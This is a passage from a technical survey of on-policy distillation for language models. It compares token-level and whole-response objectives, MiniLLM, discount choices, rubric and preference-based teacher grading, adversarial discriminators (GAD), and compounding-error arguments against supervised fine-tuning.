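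If the student never gets better at factoring, whole-response training settles on choosing A with probability 0.88. This lowers the reverse KL from 1.00 to 0.57, even though the student's first token no longer matches the teacher's. Per-token training keeps the first choice evenly split and trains the student to factor better. If that succeeds, the −2 rises to 0 and the student has no reason to avoid B. With one teacher, both objectives reach zero only when the student matches the teacher, so the choice between them matters most when the student is too weak to match it. Avoiding B also gives the student much less practice at factoring, because it factors only 12 percent of the time instead of half.

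With several teachers, the two objectives can have different best policies, even for a student that could represent any distribution. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that the best policy under whole-response reverse KL weights each token by a value summed over all its possible continuations. Take two equally weighted teachers who both give A and B a probability of 0.5 and agree on everything after A. After B there are two possible tokens, and one teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The best per-token policy chooses A half the time, but the best whole-response policy chooses it 62.5 percent of the time, because each continuation of B has a low probability under one of the teachers.

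### MiniLLM's gradient

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, trained students on the whole-response objective. With the sign set so that the student moves in the direction shown, their gradient is

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}(R_t-1)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big], \qquad R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k$$

The reward-to-go $R_t$ is the sum of the log-ratios from token $t$ to the end of the response. It leaves out earlier log-ratios because the prefix has already fixed them. Like the −1, they act as a baseline and cancel on average.

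The reward-to-go is a noisy number. Its value for the first token of a long response depends on hundreds of later random draws. Gu and colleagues reduce some of that noise by splitting $R_t$ into the token's own log-ratio $r_t$ and the later sum $R_{t+1}$, a step they call single-step decomposition:

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[-\sum_t \nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}_t\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t R_{t+1}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

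Here $\text{KL}_t$ is the reverse KL at the prefix before token $t$, so the first part is the whole-vocabulary update, which is exact at each prefix. GKD with reverse KL and only student-written text uses only this part. The second part still depends on sampled continuations, so the decomposition does not reduce the noise in the later log-ratios. In the quadratic example, the exact part is zero at the first token, and the preference for A comes entirely from the noisy part.

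### Why the sum favours short responses

At any prefix, the expected log-ratio is the negative of the reverse KL, so it is never positive. Until the student matches the teacher, each extra token therefore lowers the expected total. Gu and colleagues found that the reward-to-go favoured short responses and led students to output empty ones.

If a small student averages a log-ratio of −0.05 per token, a 20-token response totals −1 and a 200-token response totals −10. If the teacher gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the response immediately, a student that always does so scores log 0.001, or about −6.9. This is higher than −10, so the whole-response objective favors an empty response over a 200-token one. The bias is in the objective itself and would remain even if the gradient had no noise.

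MiniLLM's remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the later sum with something close to an average:

$$R^{\text{norm}}_{t+1}=\frac{1}{T-t-1}\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r_k$$

A long response now contributes about −0.05 to the weight of its first token, whether it is 20 or 200 tokens long. The token that ends the response keeps its own log-ratio in full. If the student ends the response immediately with probability 0.01 and the teacher does so with probability 0.001, that log-ratio is −2.3, so writing an answer is again the better choice.

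The normalised update is no longer the gradient of the whole-response reverse KL, and it weakens penalties for isolated mistakes. If the log-ratio of −2 after token B were followed by 99 log-ratios of zero, the penalty on B would shrink to about −0.02.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, use almost the same formula. They add the average of the later log-ratios to the token's own, and report that this discourages responses that are too short or too long. *SAVOR* (2026) builds on their method and keeps this average.

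### The choice of discount

A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives a range of methods between the two objectives. The weight on token $t$ becomes

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

The weight is the token's own log-ratio when $\gamma = 0$ and the full reward-to-go when $\gamma = 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a log-ratio 100 tokens later counts for 37 percent of its value, and one 500 tokens later counts for less than 1 percent. In the quadratic example, the logit change for A is $0.5\gamma$.

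Thinking Machines set the discount to zero for simplicity. In a side note to the post, the company wrote that larger values are more mathematically correct but did not improve performance in practice. It gave no figures for those trials, so it is hard to know how large an effect they could have detected. A discount of zero also lets developers train on responses cut short. With a larger discount, the weights of tokens near the cut would be missing the log-ratios of the tokens after it.

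*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* points out that a discount, unlike a baseline, changes the expected update. It also offers a more favourable reading, in which the discount gives less weight to the teacher's later scores, which may be less reliable because the student has written more of the preceding text. The survey proposes training a separate network to predict the reward-to-go at each prefix, and hypothesises that this could retain later credit with less noise.

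### How much noise later credit adds

In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) derive worst-case bounds on the variance of the two updates, assuming that no log-ratio and no single token's gradient exceeds a fixed size. For a response of $T$ tokens, the per-token update is a sum of $T$ bounded products, so its variance grows at most as $T^2$. The whole-response update multiplies a sum of $T$ log-ratios by a sum of $T$ gradients, so its variance can grow as $T^4$. Doubling the length of a response multiplies the per-token bound by 4 and the whole-response bound by 16.

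These are upper limits, so the group also measured the variance in a toy problem. A network of about 4,000 parameters had to move a point along a line, from +2 to a target at −3 in one task and from −2 to +3 in the other, with a separate teacher for each. The group trained students with discounts of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, using three random seeds for each. In several runs, gradient variance at 0.75 or 1 stayed ten to several thousand times as high as at smaller discounts. Students with a discount of 0 consistently learned to move towards the targets, while those with a discount of 1 often drifted away and settled in the wrong place.

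The toy problem shows that later credit can ruin training, but it doesn't show that this happens in a language model. Fu and colleagues' formula also doesn't subtract a baseline, so some of the noise may be avoidable. In real responses, though, a single extreme token can do a lot of damage. Zhang and colleagues recorded an end-of-response token with an advantage of −22.53. With a discount of 1, it would add −22.53 to the weight of every token before it.

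*β-OPSD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the discount on a language model and got the opposite result. The teacher is the same Qwen3-1.7B model as the student, with the reference solution added to its prompt. The student's target at each prefix is halfway between its own logits and the teacher's. The table gives average accuracy over 12 attempts at each problem in three mathematics competitions.

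| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.00 | 37.22 | 14.44 |
| Own log-ratio only | 49.44 | 32.78 | 13.06 |
| Later log-ratios included, discount 0.99 | 50.56 | 38.33 | 16.67 |

Crediting tokens for their effect on later tokens helped on all three. The gain was four more correct answers out of 360 on AIME 2024 and 20 more on AIME 2025. However, the comparison is with per-token training, the usual method, which left this student worse than it was before training. Thinking Machines had a separate teacher and a per-token method that worked well, so later credit had less room to help.

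The halfway target probably matters too. When Xu and colleagues used the teacher's own probabilities as the target and still credited each token for its effect on later tokens, the student scored 47.30, 35.53 and 14.44, no better than before training. Moving the target halfway back towards the student roughly halves the log-ratios, which makes their sum less noisy.

Xie and colleagues limit the log-ratios even more strictly. Their target gives the teacher a weight $\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2 and the student the rest, which changes the log-ratio to

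$$\tilde r_t=\log\big(\alpha\,e^{r_t}+1-\alpha\big)$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ this can't fall below −0.105, so the −22.53 would become −0.105. Their 8-billion-parameter student reached 50.4 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 24.6 percent for ordinary on-policy distillation. Their ablations show that the softened target and the reuse of each batch for several updates both matter, but they do not isolate the effect of later credit. The evidence for later credit in language models therefore comes mainly from one small student, and the developers of both methods had first limited extreme log-ratios.

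### What the per-token update cannot penalise

A discount of zero does little harm when the mistake is in the token itself, like the wrong "12" in the museum problem. It is a bigger problem when both models give a token high probability but the token leads to a situation the student handles badly, such as the first step of a factoring attempt. The per-token update may improve how the student continues from there, but it can't discourage the token that led there. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes a teacher used this way as myopic because it guides the next token without regard to later ones.

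Counting later effects matters most when a token leads to text unlike anything the teacher would write. Fu and colleagues found more extreme gaps between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities at several later positions in long responses, which suggests that the teacher's scores get noisier as the student's text goes on. A per-token update uses those scores without adjustment and does not penalize the earlier token for the text that followed.

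Counting later scores toward a token's reward would discourage a bad token only if those scores were low. Suppose the student drifts into text so predictable that both models agree on every next token. The log-ratios there are close to zero, which is better than the −0.05 per token that a sensible answer gets in the length example. The per-token update does not credit these later scores to the token that started the drift, but the whole-response update does, and so makes that token more likely. Gu and colleagues trained with later credit and still saw students produce repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly. They countered this by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the sampling.

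Another option is to have the student continue a response that the teacher has begun. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* so that more of the student's training is on text the teacher can score reliably. They also discard, limit or replace the signal at tokens where the two models differ sharply. On three mathematics benchmarks, discarding the signal at these tokens raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average from 46.8 to 47.7, and replacing it with a forward KL over the teacher's top tokens raised the average to 49.0.

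## Teachers that grade whole responses

Token-level scores help only when the developer can get the teacher's log-probabilities for the student's text and wants the student to write as the teacher does. Many teachers return only text, which *SODA* (2026) describes as the practical reality of distilling from a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude. An open teacher can also be unsuitable if its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, differs from the student's. One model may treat "42" as a single token and another as "4" followed by "2", so their probabilities don't line up position by position. Researchers have developed ways to align two vocabularies, but a teacher that grades the response as text doesn't need them.

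A developer may also want good responses whether or not the teacher would have written them, and a teacher's likelihood isn't a reliable guide to correctness. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, compared correct and wrong solutions from a fixed set for AIME 2024 problems. The correct solution had the higher teacher log-likelihood only 35 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a similar test on AIME problems. The correct solution had the higher average token likelihood in 93.6 percent of pairs under Qwen3-8B, but in only 37.2 percent under Gemma3-12B.

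### From four grades to four advantages

Suppose the student writes four responses to one prompt and the teacher grades them 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10. GRPO, the group-relative algorithm, gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is its grade, $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's grades, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Here the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

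Every token gets the advantage of its whole response, as in REINFORCE, so a mistaken step in the best response gets +1.34 and a correct step in the worst gets −1.34.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the grades. Grades of 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 produce the same four advantages as 3, 5, 7 and 9. If the small differences are only noise in the grading, the student learns from them as strongly as it would from large, real differences. When all four grades are equal, every advantage is zero and, as *DiffGate* (2026) points out, the prompt provides no learning signal.

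A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3, bits of information. Identifying one bad token among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so it would require at least three grades even if each were as informative as possible. In practice it takes far more, because the student doesn't choose its responses to isolate the mistake. On-policy distillation returns 1,000 separate log-ratios for the same response, and one strongly negative value can mark the bad token from that single response. But having more numbers isn't always an advantage, because the log-ratios measure agreement with the teacher, while a grade can measure correctness.

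### A number

The simplest way to get a score is to show the teacher the prompt and the response and ask for a grade from 1 to 10. A program reads the number from the reply and uses it as the reward.

Shen and colleagues ask only whether the reasoning is right, and they make the teacher answer "Yes" or "No". Instead of the word itself they use the probabilities of the two words:

$$r = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}\right)$$

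$\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the reward changes, and rewards below a chosen threshold become zero. With $\tau = 1$, a teacher that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.1 produces a reward of 0.89. The method needs only one forward pass and works across tokenisers, but the developer needs two of the teacher's log-probabilities.

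Shen and colleagues compared kinds of grade using pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, the yes-or-no reward ranked the correct solution first in 88 percent of pairs from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A 1-to-10 grade based on a fixed rubric did so in 74.5 percent. Some of this difference probably comes from ties, which counted as failures and are common with whole-number grades. Ties are also a drawback in training, because two responses with the same grade get the same advantage.

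They then trained a student with 125 million parameters. SFT alone brought it to 25.3 percent on GSM8K. Training with a verifier on 7,356 questions with known answers raised that to 30.5 percent, and training with the teacher's yes-or-no reward on about 385,000 questions without known answers raised it to 33.1 percent. The teacher's reward was less precise than the verifier's, but it led to a better score because it could be used on many more questions. However, the student reached 36.0 percent when a verifier used GPT-4's sometimes faulty answers to the same 385,000 questions as its answer key. In that experiment, a teacher was more useful for writing answers than for grading them, although GPT-4 was not the teacher that did the grading. Some runs that relied on the teacher's grade alone also collapsed, and adding a verifier on labelled questions prevented this.

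### A rubric

A rubric divides the grade into separate questions. For each prompt, Hong and colleagues show the teacher four of its own solutions and eight by the student, and ask it to write between 4 and 12 criteria that capture what the student's solutions lack, with a weight for each. The teacher then checks each student solution against each criterion, without seeing its own solutions or knowing who wrote the one in front of it. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the reward is the weighted pass rate:

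$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

One example problem is to find whole numbers $n$ that make $n^3 + 3n^2 + 2n + 1$ divisible by 2024. There are none, because the expression is always odd. One student solution factorises the expression correctly but never gives the general argument about odd and even numbers. Another makes up a derivation and guesses 337.

| Criterion | Weight | Partial solution | Made-up solution |
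|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an explicit final answer | 5 | Pass | Pass |
| Identifies the odd-even obstruction | 5 | Fail | Fail |
| Factorises the expression correctly | 4 | Pass | Fail |
| Each step follows from the last | 5 | Pass | Fail |
| No invented numbers or guesses | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Reward | | 17/22 = 0.77 | 5/22 = 0.23 |

The grader gave the two solutions 0.70 and 0.55 when asked for a single number. Hong and colleagues stress that the rubric's margin is 3.6 times as wide. Width alone doesn't matter in GRPO, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A wider margin helps if the noise in the grades doesn't grow with it, because the better solution then scores higher more often.

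The method did very well compared with token-level scores. Hong and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B student with a Qwen3-30B-A3B teacher on the same problems for each method. The second column of results shows the average across four sets of competition problems.

| | AIME 2024 | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 24.2 | 15.6 |
| SFT on teacher text | 26.7 | 17.3 |
| On-policy distillation from log-probabilities | 47.9 | 32.8 |
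| Rubric rewards | 63.3 | 45.9 |
| Teacher | 76.3 | 56.5 |

The student trained with rubric rewards matched the other on-policy student's best AIME 2024 result after 1,600 training samples instead of 15,400, and in 5.5 hours instead of 34.4. The bit-counting argument would imply that it needed more training than the other student.

Nearly all the gain came from grading finished solutions, and the rubric format added only a little. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 24.2 percent to 62.5 when the teacher gave each response one overall number, and to 65.0 when it used the rubric. On such problems a capable teacher can usually judge whether the answer is right, so its grade works much like a verifier's. The main comparisons don't include a student trained with an actual verifier, so they don't show how much the teacher's grades add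 to an answer key.

The design of the rubric still matters. When the teacher wrote criteria from one of its solutions instead of four, the student reached only 47.1 percent, compared with 60.8 percent for a generic rubric that the teacher wrote from the prompt alone. Hong and colleagues warn that criteria based on one solution can penalise other valid routes, which is the problem that grading was meant to avoid.

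Developers may already use rubric grading on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude act as a reward model for reinforcement learning by sending it rubric-based grading tasks.

### A preference between two responses

A teacher can choose the better of two responses without a consistent scoring scale. To turn these choices into a reward, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response $A$ beats response $B$ is $\sigma(r(A) - r(B))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $A$ has a reward of 2 and $B$ has a reward of 0.5, $A$ should win 82 percent of the time. Developers train a reward model to make the teacher's recorded choices likely under this formula, then use it to grade the student's new responses.

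This is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the human judges in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a language model. It is a form of distillation when the judging model is stronger than the student. The student learns which responses the teacher rates higher, and may never train on text the teacher wrote.

A language model can grade the student directly, without a separate reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compares a student graded this way with one graded by a reward model trained on a language model's feedback. Human annotators preferred the first student's summaries to those of an SFT model 74 percent of the time, and the second student's 68 percent of the time. The paper suggests that the reward model loses some of the language model's judgement and becomes less accurate as the student's responses change. Direct grading takes more compute,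 though, because the language model has to process every response the student writes.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the student on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a reward model or sampling during training. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to question whether AI feedback was worth the extra effort. Developers at the time often ran SFT on text from GPT-3.5 and then used preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The paper found that, in this setup, the preferences often raised a student's win rate against an older model by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4 text alone did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's preferences brought no significant improvement. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback had come from switching to a better teacher.

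That is a good reason to check which model wrote the SFT text in any such comparison. The finding is weaker evidence about methods that keep grading new responses, because these experiments used pairs fixed in advance, each with one response from the SFT teacher and one from the student after SFT.

A developer can even assume, without asking, that the teacher's response is better. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, where the teacher is the same model as the student but has extra information in its prompt. They pair each teacher response with a new student response and train the student to favour the teacher's.

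### A discriminator that learns to tell teacher from student

The same assumption can produce a reward model without a single judgement from the teacher. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation (GAD) at Microsoft Research. A second model, the discriminator, returns a score $D$ for a response and learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's. The student learns to write responses that score highly. Writing $y_T$ for the teacher's response and $y$ for the student's, both models train on one quantity:

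$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y)\big)\big]$$

The discriminator is trained to lower this loss, and the student is trained to raise it. If the teacher's response scores 2 and the student's scores 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the student's response also scores 2, the loss rises to 0.69, the value for a discriminator that gives each response a 50% chance of being the teacher's. The student is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It writes eight responses to a prompt, the discriminator's scores serve as rewards, and GRPO turns them into advantages.

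The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, before training began. Grading every student response instead would have required about 3.2 million gradings from it. The students were five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each discriminator began as a copy of its student with an extra output for the score. For the first pass through the data, the student was trained with SFT on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learned to distinguish those answers from the student's. The student and discriminator then trained against each other for two more passes.

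GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then graded that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The figures give the student's share as a percentage of the two grades combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. "Other" is the average score on three sets of instructions from outside the training data.

| Student | LMSYS: before | SFT | GAD | Other: before | SFT | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
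| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | – | – | 49.8 | – | – |

GAD beat SFT for every student on every test set. In almost all comparisons, human annotators preferred GAD's responses in more than half of cases and the alternative in fewer than 30 percent. GAD also beat SFT in seven of eight comparisons when Qwen2.5-14B was the teacher for two Llama students, whose tokenisers don't match the teacher's.

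The table gives little support for Ye and colleagues' further conclusion that the 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to GPT-5-Chat. On the other three sets, the same student scored 49.5 before any distillation and the teacher scored 49.8. Those scores are too close for the judge to show that training closed the gap between the two models. The GAD student also wrote longer answers than the teacher, averaging 439 tokens on LMSYS compared with 329, which would help with any judge that favours length.

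The advantage over SFT is better supported, because a second group has reproduced it. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) trained two of the same students on GPT-5-Chat responses and used three other models as judges. GAD's average score was higher than SFT's under all three judges, by 0.1 to 1.9 points for the Qwen student and 1.1 to 2.4 for the Llama student.

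#### Frozen and updated discriminators

Ye and colleagues trained a student with SFT, trained a discriminator for two passes on that student's responses, and then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. When they kept updating the discriminator alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

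A result from Ma and colleagues helps explain the difference. They prove that the ideal discriminator's score is

$$D(y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt and so has no effect on the advantages. The logarithm is the sum of the token log-ratios over the whole response. An ideal discriminator would therefore recover, from text alone, the same reward that MiniLLM computes from the teacher's probabilities.

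Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and the teacher gives the first kind 80 percent of the time while the student gives it 20 percent of the time. The discriminator then scores the first kind log 16, or 2.77, above the second. If the discriminator is frozen, that difference stays the same however often the student gives the first kind, so the student maximises its reward by never giving the second. If the discriminator is updated, the difference shrinks as the student approaches the teacher's 80 percent, and is zero once the student reaches it. Freezing the discriminator has the same effect as leaving the student's own log-probability out of the token-level advantage. A frozen discriminator also can't correct its scores on new kinds of text, such as very long responses, which an updated one would soon learn to recognise as the student's.

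#### Keeping the two models balanced

Real discriminators fall well short of the ideal, and GAD depends on keeping the student and discriminator evenly matched. Without the discriminator's early training, the Qwen2.5-7B student scored 49.0 on LMSYS, slightly below SFT. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

Another problem, described in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), is that the discriminator only has to separate the teacher from the student, while GRPO uses its scores to compare the student's responses with one another. The paper proves that, for a given average student score, the discriminator's loss is lowest when all the student's responses to a prompt get the same score. In a full GAD run, the scores for about 15 percent of prompts had less than a quarter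 of the usual spread. For those prompts, as for the one with grades of 7.0 to 7.3, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise.

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest responses can lose its ability to detect earlier kinds of mistake, so Ma and colleagues fill half of each discriminator batch with older responses. The student still learns only from new responses. Adding the older responses raised GAD's average by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge.

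A discriminator is a poor choice when correctness matters most. In Hong and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2, GAD raised the student's AIME 2024 accuracy only from 24.2 to 27.5 percent, while using a numeric score from the teacher raised it to 62.5 percent. The discriminator's reward depends on whatever features distinguish the teacher's text from the student's. This is a reasonable guide in chat, where style is a large part of quality, but it is less reliable for proofs because a wrong proof can look much like a right one.

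### Grading rankings

Grades can also help when the developer has full access to the teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) studied rerankers, models that order a search engine's results according to a user's instructions. Their teacher has 4 billion parameters and their student has 1 billion.

The student scores every document, then samples a ranking by drawing one document at a time from those that remain, with probabilities given by a softmax over their scores. The teacher estimates how relevant each document is, and the reward for a ranking is its nDCG@6 based on those estimates. This standard measure ranges from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for putting relevant documents near the top of the first six places. The student samples eight rankings for each query, and GRPO turns their rewards into advantages.

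The table shows nDCG@6 on unfamiliar search tasks, this time according to the benchmark's own relevance labels.

| How the student trained | 11 tasks | All 126 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.712 | – |
| Offline distillation from the teacher's scores | 0.721 | 0.656 |
| Offline distillation from pairs of documents | 0.742 | 0.652 |
| Matching the teacher's distribution on the student's rankings | 0.739 | 0.666 |
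| Teacher rewards on the teacher's rankings | 0.736 | – |
| Teacher rewards on the student's rankings | 0.767 | 0.681 |

On the 11 tasks, rewards on the student's own rankings beat standard offline distillation by 4.6 points (a point is 0.01), the better offline method by 2.5, and on-policy distribution matching by 2.8. Both the rewards and the use of the student's own rankings seem to matter, since applying rewards to the teacher's rankings or matching the teacher's distribution on the student's rankings gave much smaller gains. Across all 126 tasks, the method's lead was 2.4 points over standard offline distillation and 1.5 over distribution matching. On data like the training set, it scored almost the same as standard offline distillation, 0.762 against 0.761.

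The reward had a built-in advantage because it used the same formula as the test. Distribution matching also trains the student to reproduce details of the teacher's scores that don't affect nDCG@6. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the rewarded student also beat the distribution-matching student, 0.829 to 0.809, on a second measure that depends only on how high the first relevant document appears.

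Fine-grained rewards also mattered. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the teacher's graded relevance estimates with hard labels, the result on the 11 tasks fell from 0.767 to 0.737, but rose on familiar data. Most of these variants ran with only one random seed. The confidence intervals for the best student and the standard offline student don't overlap, but they reflect variation between queries, not between training runs.

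## What is gained over supervised fine-tuning on teacher outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher's responses is simple and works with any teacher that returns text. Training on the student's own responses is more complicated, but its advocates claim that mistakes compound less, a small student makes better use of its capacity, training costs less, and the student forgets less of what it already knew. In most of the evidence, the student goes through SFT first, so the practical choice is usually between continuing SFT and switching to training on the student's own responses.

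### Mistakes that compound

During SFT, the student predicts each token after a prefix that the teacher wrote. In use, it continues prefixes that it wrote itself, including any mistakes. Suppose the task is to repeat a given digit, 0 or 1, 100 more times. The student has learned to copy the previous digit, but 1 percent of the time it writes the other one. Given correct prefixes, it makes an average of one mistake per 100 digits. When it writes the whole sequence itself, it gets about 29 digits wrong on average, because after a slip it keeps copying the wrong digit until it slips again.

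Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in a case like this, with error rate $\epsilon$ and length $T$. It amounts to adding up the chance that each digit is wrong:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

For short sequences, the expected number of mistakes grows almost with the square of the length. At an error rate of 1 percent, it is 0.52 for 10 digits and 1.86 for 20. In general, each of $T$ steps has a chance $\epsilon$ of going wrong, and one wrong step can spoil up to $T$ steps. If the penalty for each step is at most 1, the student's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$.

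Training on the student's own prefixes, as DAgger does, gives a bound of $uT\epsilon$. Here $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate on the prefixes it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. In the digit task, a teacher that looks back at the first digit would return to that digit immediately after an error, so $u = 1$. A student that learned to do the same, but still made errors 1 percent of the time, would get 1 digit in 100 wrong instead of 29.

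A teacher that only copies the previous digit would carry on with the wrong one. Then $u$ could be as high as 100, and the new bound would be no better than the old. So the linear bound depends on the teacher giving good advice after prefixes that it would never have written. It also depends on the student's error rate staying low on those prefixes, which may be harder to learn from than the teacher's tidier text. (DAgger's proof further assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.)

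Measurements on short responses fit the argument. Gu and colleagues estimated how much extra error a student makes because it continues prefixes it wrote itself, using a GPT-2 student with 125 million parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion. This extra error kept growing with response length for students trained on fixed text, but with MiniLLM it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens.

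The premise about the teacher looks weaker for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens to mathematics problems, cut them off at various points and had the teacher finish them. Letting the teacher continue raised accuracy by 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens of student text, but by only 2 points after 16,000. The test used only very long responses, which may be the ones where the student had already gone wrong, so the decline could be gentler on typical text.

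The same paper varied the maximum response length while training a 1.5-billion-parameter student. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. Limits of 500 and 1,000 gave the student too little to learn from, and at 10,000 and 15,000 the gains levelled off or reversed and training became unstable. Long responses should benefit most according to the compounding-error argument, but the teacher's scores are least useful near the end of them.

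### When plain imitation avoids the penalty

The quadratic bound takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) instead examines how small the error becomes when a student trains with the ordinary SFT loss on $n$ complete demonstrations. A longer demonstration contains more tokens to learn from, and a language model uses the same parameters at every position. The error rate per token can therefore fall as demonstrations get longer.

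Their first result covers an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^\ast) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J(\pi^\ast)$ and $J(\hat\pi)$ are the expected total rewards of the expert and the student, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could represent. The length of the response doesn't appear. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, then $R = 1$ and longer responses carry no penalty at all.

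The proof is based on whole responses instead of single tokens. If the student departs from the expert somewhere in 5 percent of its responses, it can lose at most 5 percent of the available reward, however badly those responses go afterwards. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the whole response, so lowering it directly limits the chance of any departure.

This is consistent with the older bound of $T^2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate per token. If the student departs from the expert somewhere in the text with probability $p$, regardless of the length $T$, then $\epsilon$ is about $p/T$ and the bound becomes $pT$, which is linear in $T$. Foster and colleagues also construct a problem in which no method does better than linear growth, even when the expert can recover from any mistake immediately and the student can ask for advice on its own prefixes. Under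 their assumptions, training on the student's own text has no general advantage.

Language models usually sample their responses, so the more relevant case is an expert that samples its actions. The gap then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. With a single reward for correctness, the gap still doesn't depend on response length. If every token can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, but this lower bound applies to on-policy methods too.

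Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, using episodes of different lengths. The student's shortfall stayed the same or shrank slightly as episodes got longer. In simplified text-generation experiments, the shortfall was largely independent of length, though they describe those results as more nuanced.

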